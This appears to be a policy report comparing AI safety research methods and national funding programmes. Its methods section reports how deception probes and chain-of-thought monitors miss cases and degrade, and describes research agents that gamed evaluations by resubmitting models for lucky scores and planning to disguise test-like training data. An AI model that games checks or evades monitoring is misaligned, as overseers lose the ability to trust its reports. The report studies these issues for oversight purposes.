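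People may be better judges of AI debates than small models are. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements on little-known scientific and technical topics, and arranged the sample so that about half of the judges started with a false belief. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. A single adviser who argued for one answer made no significant difference. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

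These human results are promising but modest. Each question had two possible answers, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that gain, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Groups did better than individuals, reaching 65.3% with weighted voting.

Debate research includes theory and experiments, which have very different costs for a funder. The theory needs mathematicians but no access to companies' models, and UK AISI has shown that a government institute can contribute to it. Experiments with human judges need participants and ordinary paid access to a model. Training a model comparable to Gemini through debate requires control of the model, so work like Kenton's will mostly remain inside companies unless they give outside researchers access.

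### Reading a model's internal state

Interpretability research tries to work out what is happening inside a model. One of its cheapest tools is the linear probe. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe combines them into a single score:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations and w is the list of their weights. The product w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. The result, p, lies between 0 and 1, and the operator reads it as the probability that the model is being deceptive.

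*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a study by LASR Labs and UK AISI, used a common method to find the weights. The researchers gave Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, a set of simple facts twice, once with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They averaged the activations at one layer over each sentence, leaving out the last five tokens (words or parts of words) so that the probe could not simply learn whether the statement was true. They then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that best separated the two conditions.

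The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Over ten collections of deceptive behaviour, the standard probe averaged 0.689 and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. When the researchers picked the best probe for each collection after seeing the results, the average rose to 0.797, an upper limit that users should not expect to reach. The wording of the two instructions explained about 71% of the differences between probes.

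Probes do much better when their training examples resemble the deception they have to catch. In the same study, probes trained on data from the test collection itself scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, also traced failures to narrow training data, and raised the AUC to about 0.98 on unfamiliar writing styles by training the probes on more varied text. These results are useful to a company that knows what kind of deception it is looking for, but less useful against a kind that nobody has seen yet.

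A detector with a high AUC can also miss many cases when false alarms are kept rare. The probe for falsified claims in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUC of 0.979 on records of Gemini agents' actions. With the alarm set to go off on 2% of harmless turns, the probe caught 56.8% of cases, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. If a company's agents take a million harmless turns a day, somebody has to review 20,000 false alarms a day at the 2% setting, or 10,000 at the 1% setting.

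The probe in that study read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, while it replayed the Gemini records. Outsiders could therefore use the method without access to Gemini's internals. However, activations from a different model can't reveal anything Gemini computed but didn't write down.

Further training can make a probe unreliable. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the average AUC on unfamiliar material fell to 0.376 after more reinforcement learning, even though nothing in that training rewarded the models for evading the probe. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. One possible reason is that the probe never measured truth. If a model gives true answers throughout the training examples because its instructions call for them, the probe cannot separate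 truth from following instructions, since the two differ only when somebody tells the model to lie.

Probe research suits a small budget. A university group can train thousands of probes on an open-weight model, as Natarajan and colleagues did, and running a probe adds little to the cost of running the model. Regulators couldn't rely on a probe yet, however. Grants would do the most good if they paid for varied collections of realistic examples of deception and for retesting probes after each round of model training, since a probe that works on one version of a model may fail on the next.

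### Monitoring written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another model, reads the reasoning and actions and assigns a suspicion score. If the score is high enough, the monitor blocks the action or passes the case to a person. Unlike a probe, the monitor can produce a sentence that a reviewer can read and dispute.

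*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes using this kind of monitoring on AI agents doing research at Anthropic. One monitor searched the records of 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 then read every flagged record in full and confirmed cheating in 39 attempts, or 2.4% of the total. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Another planned how to disguise training data that imitated a test. It is unknown how many cheats the monitor missed, and Chen and colleagues accept that an agent that tried harder to hide its cheating might have succeeded.

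OpenAI has said that its reasoning monitor, had it been running, would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The company was judging its own product after the event, but the claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly with each other.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists five conditions that must all hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. The model must need written reasoning for difficult tasks, people must be able to read that reasoning, and it must match the computation that leads to the answer. The monitor must detect the harmful parts, and the reasoning must give the monitor information that the actions alone would not.

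In 2026 three leading developers reported problems with monitoring their models' reasoning. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with its earlier models, and that it could do far more tasks without writing any reasoning. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, although its reasoning was still legible and informative. These reports are fairly strong evidence because the companies were describing their own products and had little to gain from exaggerating the problem.

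The causes are less clear. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several that other researchers have proposed. Developers may penalise suspicious reasoning, which teaches a model to hide it. They may accidentally let the reasoning influence the grade. Training a model's final answers may also change how it reasons, because the same network writes both. The paper adds a further cause, rewards that fail to capture what the developer wants.

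A model's design can also affect how easily its reasoning can be monitored. Journalists have reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, a network that passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes the next word. This would let it do more of its reasoning without writing it out. OpenAI has not fully confirmed the report. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) is the first systematic study of whether such designs make monitoring harder, but it had to rely on small public models, few of which reason well enough to test this. Outside researchers would need access to a frontier model to answer the question for that model.

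Grants can fund better monitors and measurements, but the developer decides whether a model will reason in words. Reasoning without words may be faster and cheaper, so a company that avoids it could fall behind its rivals. Davies and Bearman propose that every developer publish five indicators, one for each condition, so that a decline becomes visible and each company can see whether the others are holding back too. None of the three companies they examined publishes the full set, but each indicator has appeared in at least one company's reports. They admit that disclosure may not be enough, since OpenAI reported the drop in Astra's monitorability and still released the model.

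I would still be wrong to write the method off, a sceptical finance official might reply, because it works today.

Short grants suit research on monitoring models' reasoning, because better monitors could be useful within a year or two, whereas models might stop producing readable reasoning before a five-year programme ends. Independent measurement also deserves public money, if the funder first secures access to the raw reasoning and to the relevant details of each model's design.

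### Mathematical guarantees

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, has tried a very different approach. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, who is known as davidad. It aims to replace test results with proofs, because a test covers only the cases that somebody tried. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, describes the parts of the method:

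1. Experts and AI assistants write a *world model*, a mathematical description of a system and its surroundings and of how they change.
2. They write a *specification* that defines acceptable behaviour. It might set an upper limit on the probability of harm, compared with doing nothing.
3. An AI system searches for a *certificate*, a piece of mathematical evidence that the design meets the specification.
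4. A small, trusted program, the *verifier*, checks the certificate. If the check fails, the counterexample goes into the next search.

Suppose engineers want to show that a dam under AI control will almost never overflow. They look for a function of the dam's state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every state where the dam overflows, and on average does not rise from one moment to the next. By a standard theorem, the probability of the dam ever overflowing is at most the function's value in the starting state. If that value is 0.001, the risk is at most one in a thousand. Finding such a function can be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier, so the engineers can leave the search to an AI system they don't trust.

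The guarantee applies only to the model of the dam, so the proof will still pass if the engineers forgot to include landslides. Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to review carefully. Engineers have good equations for dams, but nobody has equations for how a chatbot's advice affects its reader, so the method will probably suit machines and software long before it suits general-purpose assistants.

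ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper" that would let a powerful AI system act only when it had a valid certificate. It also planned to pay a team to develop specialised machine learning for this purpose in 2026 and 2027, but cancelled this phase shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he expected frontier companies to develop most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work into mathematical tools that any AI system can use. It also dropped the gatekeeper as its main goal because early international agreement on one had become less likely.

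The programme now concentrates on making other systems more resilient. Its leading test case in late 2025 was a firewall with a mathematical proof of correctness, designed to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control when they send data over the internet. About a decade earlier, the American defence research agency DARPA had already shown in its HACMS programme that formally verified software can be made meaningfully secure. ARIA hopes AI will make such proofs faster and cheaper. The tools will be open source, and researchers need no special access to a frontier model to build or use them.

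This change was sensible, but it alters what public money is paying for. The original programme was meant to make powerful AI systems safe to use. A verified firewall protects a water company against attacks by AI systems, including systems that nobody has made safe. It would offer little protection against an agent that already has permission to be inside the network.

### Safeguards against misuse

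Companies that host their own models protect them in layers. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests and run classifiers, which are smaller programs that read each request and reply and block those that look harmful. A company can update a classifier within hours of discovering a new way to get past it. But classifiers also block legitimate users, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on its systems. As with probes, making a classifier more sensitive stops more criminals but also blocks more security staff.

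None of these safeguards survives the release of a model's weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the classifier, and a little extra training usually removes the refusals. One alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the beginning. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and UK AISI.

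Researchers built a two-stage filter to remove text about biological threats from training data. A list of keywords flagged suspicious documents, and a classifier then selected which of those to remove. The filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data, and then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. They also performed as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated tasks.

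The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool, so filtering is weakest for an agent with internet access. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking than to biology. A model can program well without knowing much virology, but finding a software flaw takes largely the same skills as fixing one. The filtered models were also small, at 6.9 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for a much larger model that can work out the missing facts for itself.

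The 2026 Singapore Consensus endorses data filtering, but this isn't independent confirmation, because Casper led both that document and, with O'Brien, this study. It would be worth paying another group to repeat the experiment on a larger model. This would be more expensive than probe research because each test requires training a new model, but it wouldn't need any company's permission. The results are useful only if developers of open-weight models adopt the filter, and its low running cost should make that more likely.

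### What automated researchers mean for grants

The agents that Chen and colleagues monitored for cheating were doing alignment research, and they did it well. Each was a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to correct one of ten known failures in a small open-weight model. The failures included deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). Five agents worked on each failure at the same time. Over up to 48 hours, they read a survey of earlier research, proposed training methods, ran each one for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and shared the results.

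The researchers scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test has closed half of the gap to a perfect score. The best methods improved scores on all ten failures. For each one, the top method also improved the score on a test the agents had not seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training examples for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

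Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, to propose their own methods. Each had up to eight hours, and those who submitted an idea took an average of 6.4. People submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and the researchers earned $150.

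The comparison overstates the agents' advantage, as the study partly acknowledges. Each researcher submitted one idea and could not improve it after seeing a result, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts. Researchers submitted only 30 ideas for seven failures, or about four per failure. The gap in total cost is also much smaller than the gap in hourly rates. Running five agents for the full 48 hours costs about $960 (5 × 48 × $4), excluding graphics processors, while a researcher who uses all eight hours costs $1,200. The agents' main advantage is that they can try 150 methods over a weekend.

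It has become harder to justify a two-year grant for adjusting training methods to prevent a failure that good tests can already detect, because AI agents can now do much of that work and will probably be better at it before the grant ends. ARIA drew a similar conclusion when it cancelled its machine-learning phase.

There is still a strong case for paying people to do other kinds of research, and some of the best evidence comes from the same experiment. The agents needed tests to aim at, and when they had only one, their methods did not carry over to new situations. Someone had to decide what counts as deception and build several good measures of it. The agents also depended on published research. On flattery, 98% of their methods used an approach that built on an earlier paper. Without the literature survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%, although this was a single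 run. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference, but all of them had already read the human literature.

The result is limited to what the paper's title calls "well-characterized" tasks. Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues examine harder cases in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Much alignment research consists of vague tasks with no reliable test, such as judging whether a safety argument is sound. They warn that automated research on these tasks could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers confident that an unsafe system was safe. This could happen even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone. The warning is theoretical, but an experiment that uses only tasks chosen for having good tests cannot refute it.

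Grants may need to pay for different things when AI agents do much of the research. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a study of how models learn to fool an AI judge, has one human author, who chose the questions and hypotheses, designed each stage and reviewed the results. Claude agents wrote the code, ran the experiments, computed the statistics and searched the literature. A grant for a project like this would spend less on junior programmers and more on computing and on people who can spot mistakes. UK AISI already offered computing credits and help from its own researchers along with grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

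Some grants for routine research are worth paying for as training, even when an AI agent could produce the same paper for less. People usually learn to spot mistakes by doing the routine work that agents are taking over, and governments need experts who can question a developer's claims.

### Spreading the money

A funder also has to consider whether its methods would fail together. Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, both miss only 1%. If they miss the same actions, the figure stays at 10%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises this question about alignment methods in general. Debate with an AI judge and monitoring of written reasoning both rely on a weaker model to check text written by a stronger one, so a system that learns to fool the judge may well fool the monitor. A probe uses different evidence, the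 model's internal activations. A mathematical proof doesn't depend on the system's honesty, though it applies to far fewer situations.

Access to models matters as much as the budget. A country with no agreement with a frontier developer can still do first-rate work on the theory of debate, probes for open-weight models, verified software and data filtering. Britain has early access to leading models, so it can do more good by also testing whether monitoring still works on them, which very few others can do. In the table, "maturity" means how close a method is to dependable everyday use, and "cost" means the cost of research that could change what developers do.

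| Method | Maturity | Need for access to frontier models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Low to medium: strong theory and one good training result in mathematics | None for theory, ordinary paid access for tests with human judges, full access for training | Low for theory, high for training |
| Linear probes | Low to medium: good on familiar kinds of deception, with too many misses and false alarms elsewhere | Low for research, high for use on a company's own model | Low |
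| Monitoring of written reasoning | Medium to high, but falling: already in use and becoming less dependable | High: raw reasoning and details of the model's design | Low to medium |
| Mathematical guarantees | Medium for small pieces of software, low for systems that contain neural networks | Low | High |
| Classifiers on hosted models | High: in everyday use, though users can get around them | High for realistic tests | Medium |
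| Filtering of training data | Medium: a strong result on small models and one field of knowledge | Low for research, but developers have to adopt it | Medium to high |

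## What national programmes pay for

Few governments have a budget line called AI safety research. The money comes from the budgets of testing institutes, science councils and defence agencies, and officials describe it in whatever terms suit their wider policy. The sums also differ in how firm they are. Money is *announced* when a minister has promised it, *committed* when it is in an approved budget or a signed grant agreement, and *spent* when the recipient has it. Most published figures are for money announced or committed, and some of it never reaches the research it was meant for.

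### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain publishes some of the clearest figures. The science ministry, DSIT (2025), planned to give UK AISI £66 million in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, enough to maintain its current operations. The £240 million total for those four years appears in the UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, although the yearly amount is 9% lower than in 2025/26 even before inflation. DSIT warns that its figures are a guide and that actual spending may differ.

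A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, but did not say over how many years. Spread over the three financial years from 2027/28, the money would raise the institute's annual budget by £40 million, from £60 million to £100 million. Spread over five years, it would add only £24 million a year. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes the pressure on ministers at the time. An OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health statistics website during training. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

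Outside researchers get only part of the UK AI Security Institute's money. The government set the institute's Challenge Fund at £5 million, equal to one month of its planned budget. According to the institute's *Grants*, universities and non-profits in Britain and abroad can apply for £50,000 to £200,000 per project, so the fund can support 25 to 100 projects. Topics include misuse, cyberattacks, failures in critical systems and attempts to bypass safeguards. Applicants must propose work that would not happen without the grant.

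The process is quick for a public funder. Shortlisting takes two to four weeks, a full application about two more, and the decision up to another four, so an applicant should have an answer within about ten weeks. Shortlisted applicants improve their proposals with a researcher from the institute. The institute pays grants monthly in arrears, after receiving reports on agreed milestones. This protects taxpayers, but recipients have to cover salaries until the money arrives. A large university can do this easily, but a non-profit with three employees may need the advance payment that the institute allows in exceptional cases.

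An earlier scheme, for systemic safety, supports 20 projects on how AI failures could spread through financial markets, healthcare and energy grids.

### ARIA and the university laboratories

ARIA makes larger investments. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, or about £15 million a year if it lasts four years. DSIT plans to raise the agency's total budget from £220 million in 2026/27 to £400 million in 2029/30, but this covers every subject ARIA works on, including robots for adult social care.

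ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes the programme's current £20 million call for software with machine-checked proofs of its security. ARIA wants to fund three to six teams to build the software, at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and another team to try to break into it, at £2 million to £3 million. One building team could receive at least half as much as the entire Challenge Fund. Grants of this size make sense for production-grade software, which a university group can't build on £200,000, but the results will depend on very few teams.

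A newer ARIA programme, Scaling Trust, has £49.8 million for tools that let AI agents coordinate and negotiate securely for the people they represent. *ARIA Scaling Trust* lists grants of £2 million to £3 million for research centres, £100,000 to £300,000 for exploratory projects, and £200,000 to £2 million for tool builders. Individuals and start-ups can apply. Innovate UK Business Connect lists projects of 3 to 18 months, with possible renewal. Whether this is safety research is debatable, because secure communication between agents would prevent some attacks but also make agents more useful and more widespread.

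The "£60 million for AI laboratories" in British announcements has even less to do with safety research. In June 2026 UKRI, the main public research funder, chose Oxford and University College London (UCL) to lead one laboratory each. It had originally planned one laboratory with £40 million. The UCL laboratory, SOFAIR, will develop open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware. The Oxford laboratory, BOLD, will look for ways for AI to learn without vast central computing power. The stated aims are cheaper AI, British spin-out companies and less dependence on foreign suppliers. Jakob Foerster, who leads BOLD, also wants AI that is "better aligned with human needs", and the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI research lab* (2026) lists AI safety among the university's strengths. Neither statement specifies how much of the money will go to safety.

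Saran (2026) reports in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* that the money covers six years, an average of £10 million a year for the two laboratories together. UKRI has committed only about £8 million to each so far, and the remaining £44 million depends on an assessment in autumn 2026. At least £2 million per laboratory will support ten or more doctoral students, some of whom may later work on safeguards. The research could make oversight easier or harder, since a new way of learning might produce models that are easier to understand or models that do even less of their reasoning in words.

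### Canada and the United States

Canada's 2024 budget gave its AI Safety Institute C$50 million over five years. CIFAR, a research organisation in Toronto, received C$27 million to run the institute's research programme, which Davidson (2025) describes as independent and multidisciplinary in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*. Through CIFAR, Canada also promised up to $1 million to the Alignment Project, the international fund that UK AISI leads. In March 2026 CIFAR awarded just over $1 million for research on the social side of AI safety.

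Canada's AI minister cited a much larger sum in September 2026: $150 million for Yoshua Bengio's work. If that figure is in Canadian dollars, it is three times the institute's five-year budget. The money is also for alignment itself, since Bengio wants to build AI that is safe by design. Canada has in effect put far more money into one scientist's approach than it has spread over many groups.

In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House recommended that DARPA lead a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness against attack, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). It also recommended that government agencies and universities hold a hackathon for academics to look for weaknesses in AI systems. The White House wanted this work because developers cannot fully explain why their models behave as they do,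 which makes the models hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake. The plan did not set a budget for any of it. Agencies could use new money from Congress, rename an older programme and use its funding, or not carry out the work.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and philanthropic funders announced $20 million for NSF's 2023 Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. The first round awarded $10.9 million to 11 university projects, about $1 million each. DARPA has supported related work for military purposes. Its AIQ programme funds research into mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do, and its SABER programme pays for teams that attack AI systems meant for the battlefield.

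CAISI, by contrast, mainly tests models and develops standards. It concentrates on risks that agencies can demonstrate, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and has also assessed Chinese models, including DeepSeek's. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in the 2024 financial year. That is about £7.5 million at Reuters' rate of about $1.33 to the pound, or an eighth of UK AISI's planned yearly budget.

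### The European Union, Asia and Australia

The European Commission buys much of its expertise under contract. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to provide technical help with AI safety. The work includes tests for chemical and biological risks, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation. The EU's AI Office needs such tests to enforce the AI Act against developers of the most capable models. If the contracts last three years, the spending comes to about €3 million a year. Contractors deliver what the office orders, so contracts are a poor way to support research whose outcome nobody can specify in advance.

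The EU also funds research on trustworthy AI through Horizon Europe, its general research programme. Britain contributes to Horizon Europe, and DSIT plans to pay £2.1 billion towards EU programmes in 2026/27, which is 35 times UK AISI's budget. How much of that will go to AI safety won't be known until the EU has chosen the projects.

Japan and South Korea placed their institutes inside existing organisations. Japan's is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency and has published guides to evaluating AI systems and testing them with simulated attacks. South Korea's opened in November 2024 at ETRI, a large state laboratory for electronics and telecommunications, and has a legal basis in the country's AI Basic Act. Each host's budget may therefore cover some of its institute's costs, such as buildings or shared staff.

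In 2022 Singapore announced S$50 million for a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, and in 2024 it made the centre its AI safety institute. Some of the money therefore went to privacy and other trust technologies before the institute existed. In January 2026 the government announced more than S$1 billion for public AI research up to 2030, with responsible AI as one of several subjects. Australia promised A$29.9 million in late 2025 for a new institute to test models and advise regulators.

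China's public funding is the hardest to count. The country's counterpart to the foreign institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is an alliance of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks with their own budgets. The National Natural Science Foundation has included language model safety and alignment in a wider call on generative AI. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory builds models as well as testing them, so its total budget is a poor guide to its safety work. Counting only named safety programmes would wrongly put China close to zero, since Chinese scientists contributed to both Singapore lists and publish regularly on alignment.

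### The programmes side by side

| Body or programme | Sum and period | Per year | Methods covered | Who may apply | Date and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, planned budget | £240m, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | 240 ÷ 4 = £60m | Model testing, research on safeguards and alignment | Outsiders only through grant schemes | October 2025, committed |
| UK AISI, extra money | £120m, no period | 120 ÷ 3 = £40m if over three years | Testing, research, technical standards | As above | October 2026, announced |
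| UK AISI Challenge Fund | £5m in total | One-off | Misuse, cyber, critical systems, stronger safeguards | Universities and non-profits worldwide | March 2025, announced |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59m | 59 ÷ 4 = £15m if over four years | Mathematical guarantees, verified software | Teams, through calls | Began 2024, partly committed |
| ARIA, Scaling Trust | £49.8m | 49.8 ÷ 4 = £12m if over four years | Secure coordination between agents | Individuals, start-ups and others | Open in 2026, partly committed |
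| UKRI, Oxford and UCL | Up to £60m, six years | 60 ÷ 6 = £10m | New AI designs, safety only in part | Already chosen | June 2026, £16m committed |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m, five years | 50 ÷ 5 = C$10m | Alignment, evaluation, social research | Researchers, through CIFAR | 2024, committed |
| Canada, Bengio's work | $150m, no period | Unknown | AI that is safe by design | Already chosen | Cited September 2026, announced |
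| US AI Action Plan | None | None | Interpretability, control, robustness | Left to the agencies | July 2025, announced |
| US NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20m with philanthropists | One-off | Safety of learning systems | US universities and non-profits | 2023, $10.9m awarded in the first round |
| US institute, now CAISI | Up to $10m, one year | $10m | Testing, standards | Not a grant scheme | 2024, committed |
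| European Commission contracts | About €9m | 9 ÷ 3 = €3m if over three years | Tests for severe risks | Bidders for contracts | 2025, announced |
| Japan, South Korea | Within larger bodies | Unknown | Testing, guides, standards | Mostly in-house | Since 2024 |
| Singapore, Digital Trust Centre | S$50m | 50 ÷ 5 = S$10m if over five years | Testing, trust technologies | Local researchers and partners | 2022, announced |
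| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9m | 29.9 ÷ 4 = A$7m if over four years | Testing, advice to regulators | Mostly in-house | Late 2025, announced |
| China | Within general science budgets | Unknown | Alignment, testing | Chinese institutions | No separate total |

No entry in the table is marked "spent". Awarded grants come closest, because a recipient who meets the milestones will normally get the money.

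### Alignment or testing

Britain and Canada fund alignment research. Both have strong universities and neither is home to the largest AI developers, so research is one of the few ways they can influence how companies build AI. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* makes a similar point about Britain's interest in evaluation. The United States has funded some related research but has left most work on aligning frontier models to its companies. The EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia focus more on testing, standards and advice, which produce results a ministry can use within a year.

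A government that prefers to fund testing is not necessarily free-riding. A test in Korean or Malay may find failures that a British laboratory would miss, and a regulator needs its own evidence before it can confront a company. But if every government favours testing for these reasons, they will learn much more about which models are unsafe than about how to fix them.

British ministers justify the spending mainly on grounds of security and economic growth. The statement in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) presents protection against AI's risks as a condition for the prosperity AI is supposed to bring. The government expected the Challenge Fund to raise public trust and so encourage firms to adopt AI. It even made this argument for alignment research, saying that "solving alignment removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption", according to Transformer's *UK launches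 £15 million AI alignment project*.

The argument that safety research increases AI adoption probably helps to win money from a finance ministry, but a programme that has to show higher adoption will tend to favour work on everyday errors. Firms will adopt AI sooner if it stops making mistakes in invoices, for example, but they gain little from research on whether a much more capable system would deceive its overseers.

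### What companies contribute

On 14 October 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, pledged computing worth $250 million to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. It will provide $50 million worth a year for five years through its cloud partners in Britain. Most of it is for the wider safety and security community. The rest will support Imperial College London and two laboratories, BOLD and SOFAIR, which UKRI is paying to make AI less dependent on huge amounts of computing.

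The pledge is for computing capacity, which Nvidia itself valued at $50 million. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, that would buy about 16.7 million chip-hours, enough to run 1,900 chips for a year. This would be very useful for repeating the data-filtering experiments on larger models, or for training models through debate. But it can't pay researchers' salaries, so it doesn't help a group that has no one to design the experiments. If chip prices halve, researchers will get twice as many chip-hours if the pledge is fixed in dollars, but the same number, worth half as much, if it is for a fixed number of chips.

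At the exchange rate used earlier, $50 million is about £37.5 million, more than half of UK AISI's planned yearly budget. Nvidia has a commercial interest in agents that customers trust, so the government has reason to keep enough computing power of its own for research that a chip supplier might not like, though not to refuse the offer.

OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's new biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits, which let researchers use the companies' models for free. The programme has £165 million in public money. The offer has no minimum, and the credits cost the companies less than list price to provide, or nothing if they go unused.

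Philanthropists give cash, but in smaller amounts. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder in the field and Transformer's main backer, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Safeguarded AI alone is worth about $20 million a year, assuming its funding is spread over four years.

### Why the totals cannot simply be added

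The UK's October 2026 AI security package funds a wide range of work. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put it at around £600 million. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology industry's trade body techUK, counted £415 million for AI security: £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million (29%) for UK AISI, £60 million for a "cyber shield" and £70 million for a centre that finds software flaws. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate rogue AI agents. The unit's work is closer to loss of control than anything else in the package except UK AISI, but techUK's list omits it.

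Even careful readers could reach very different totals for Britain. The next table spreads the October money over three years and each ARIA programme over four.

| What the reader counts | Added per year | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's planned budget and Safeguarded AI | 60 + 15 = £75m | £75m |
| Also the extra money for UK AISI, Scaling Trust, and the Oxford and UCL laboratories | 40 + 12 + 10 = £62m | £137m |
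| Also biosecurity and cyber defence | (165 + 60 + 70) ÷ 3 = £98m | £235m |
| Also Nvidia's computing and the model credits, at full value | 38 + 67 = £105m | £340m |

The largest total is four and a half times the smallest, and each is defensible. The biosecurity laboratory will use AI to detect dangerous pathogens and won't make any AI model safer, but it arguably belongs if societal resilience counts as safety research, as it does in the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Even the smallest total includes model testing that some people would call regulation rather than research.

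A budget's purpose can also change while its name stays the same. Since ARIA changed direction, much of the £59 million for Safeguarded AI should be counted as cybersecurity funding. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) separately lists the £18 million call for the cancelled machine-learning phase, but that money is part of the £59 million, so adding the two figures counts it twice. Governments also repackage existing funding. techUK says the Budget does this with its money for quantum technology, but regards its money for AI security as new.

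Joint funds also cause double counting. Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project appears in Canadian announcements and again in the fund's total. Financial years begin in April in Britain, July in Australia and October in the United States, so "2026" covers different months in each country. Salary differences are a bigger problem than exchange rates, because £200,000 pays for more research in a country where researchers earn less.

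As a modest improvement, each government could publish a list of its grants with the method, the amount paid and the dates, and list computing separately. Outsiders could then apply their own definition. Auditors would still have to check whether the research took place.

### Beside the companies' investment

Tom's Hardware (2026) put the capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026 at about $725 billion, or $83 million an hour (725 billion ÷ 8,760). At that rate, the four companies would spend the equivalent of UK AISI's planned annual budget of about $80 million in roughly an hour, and the largest British total above in about five and a half hours.

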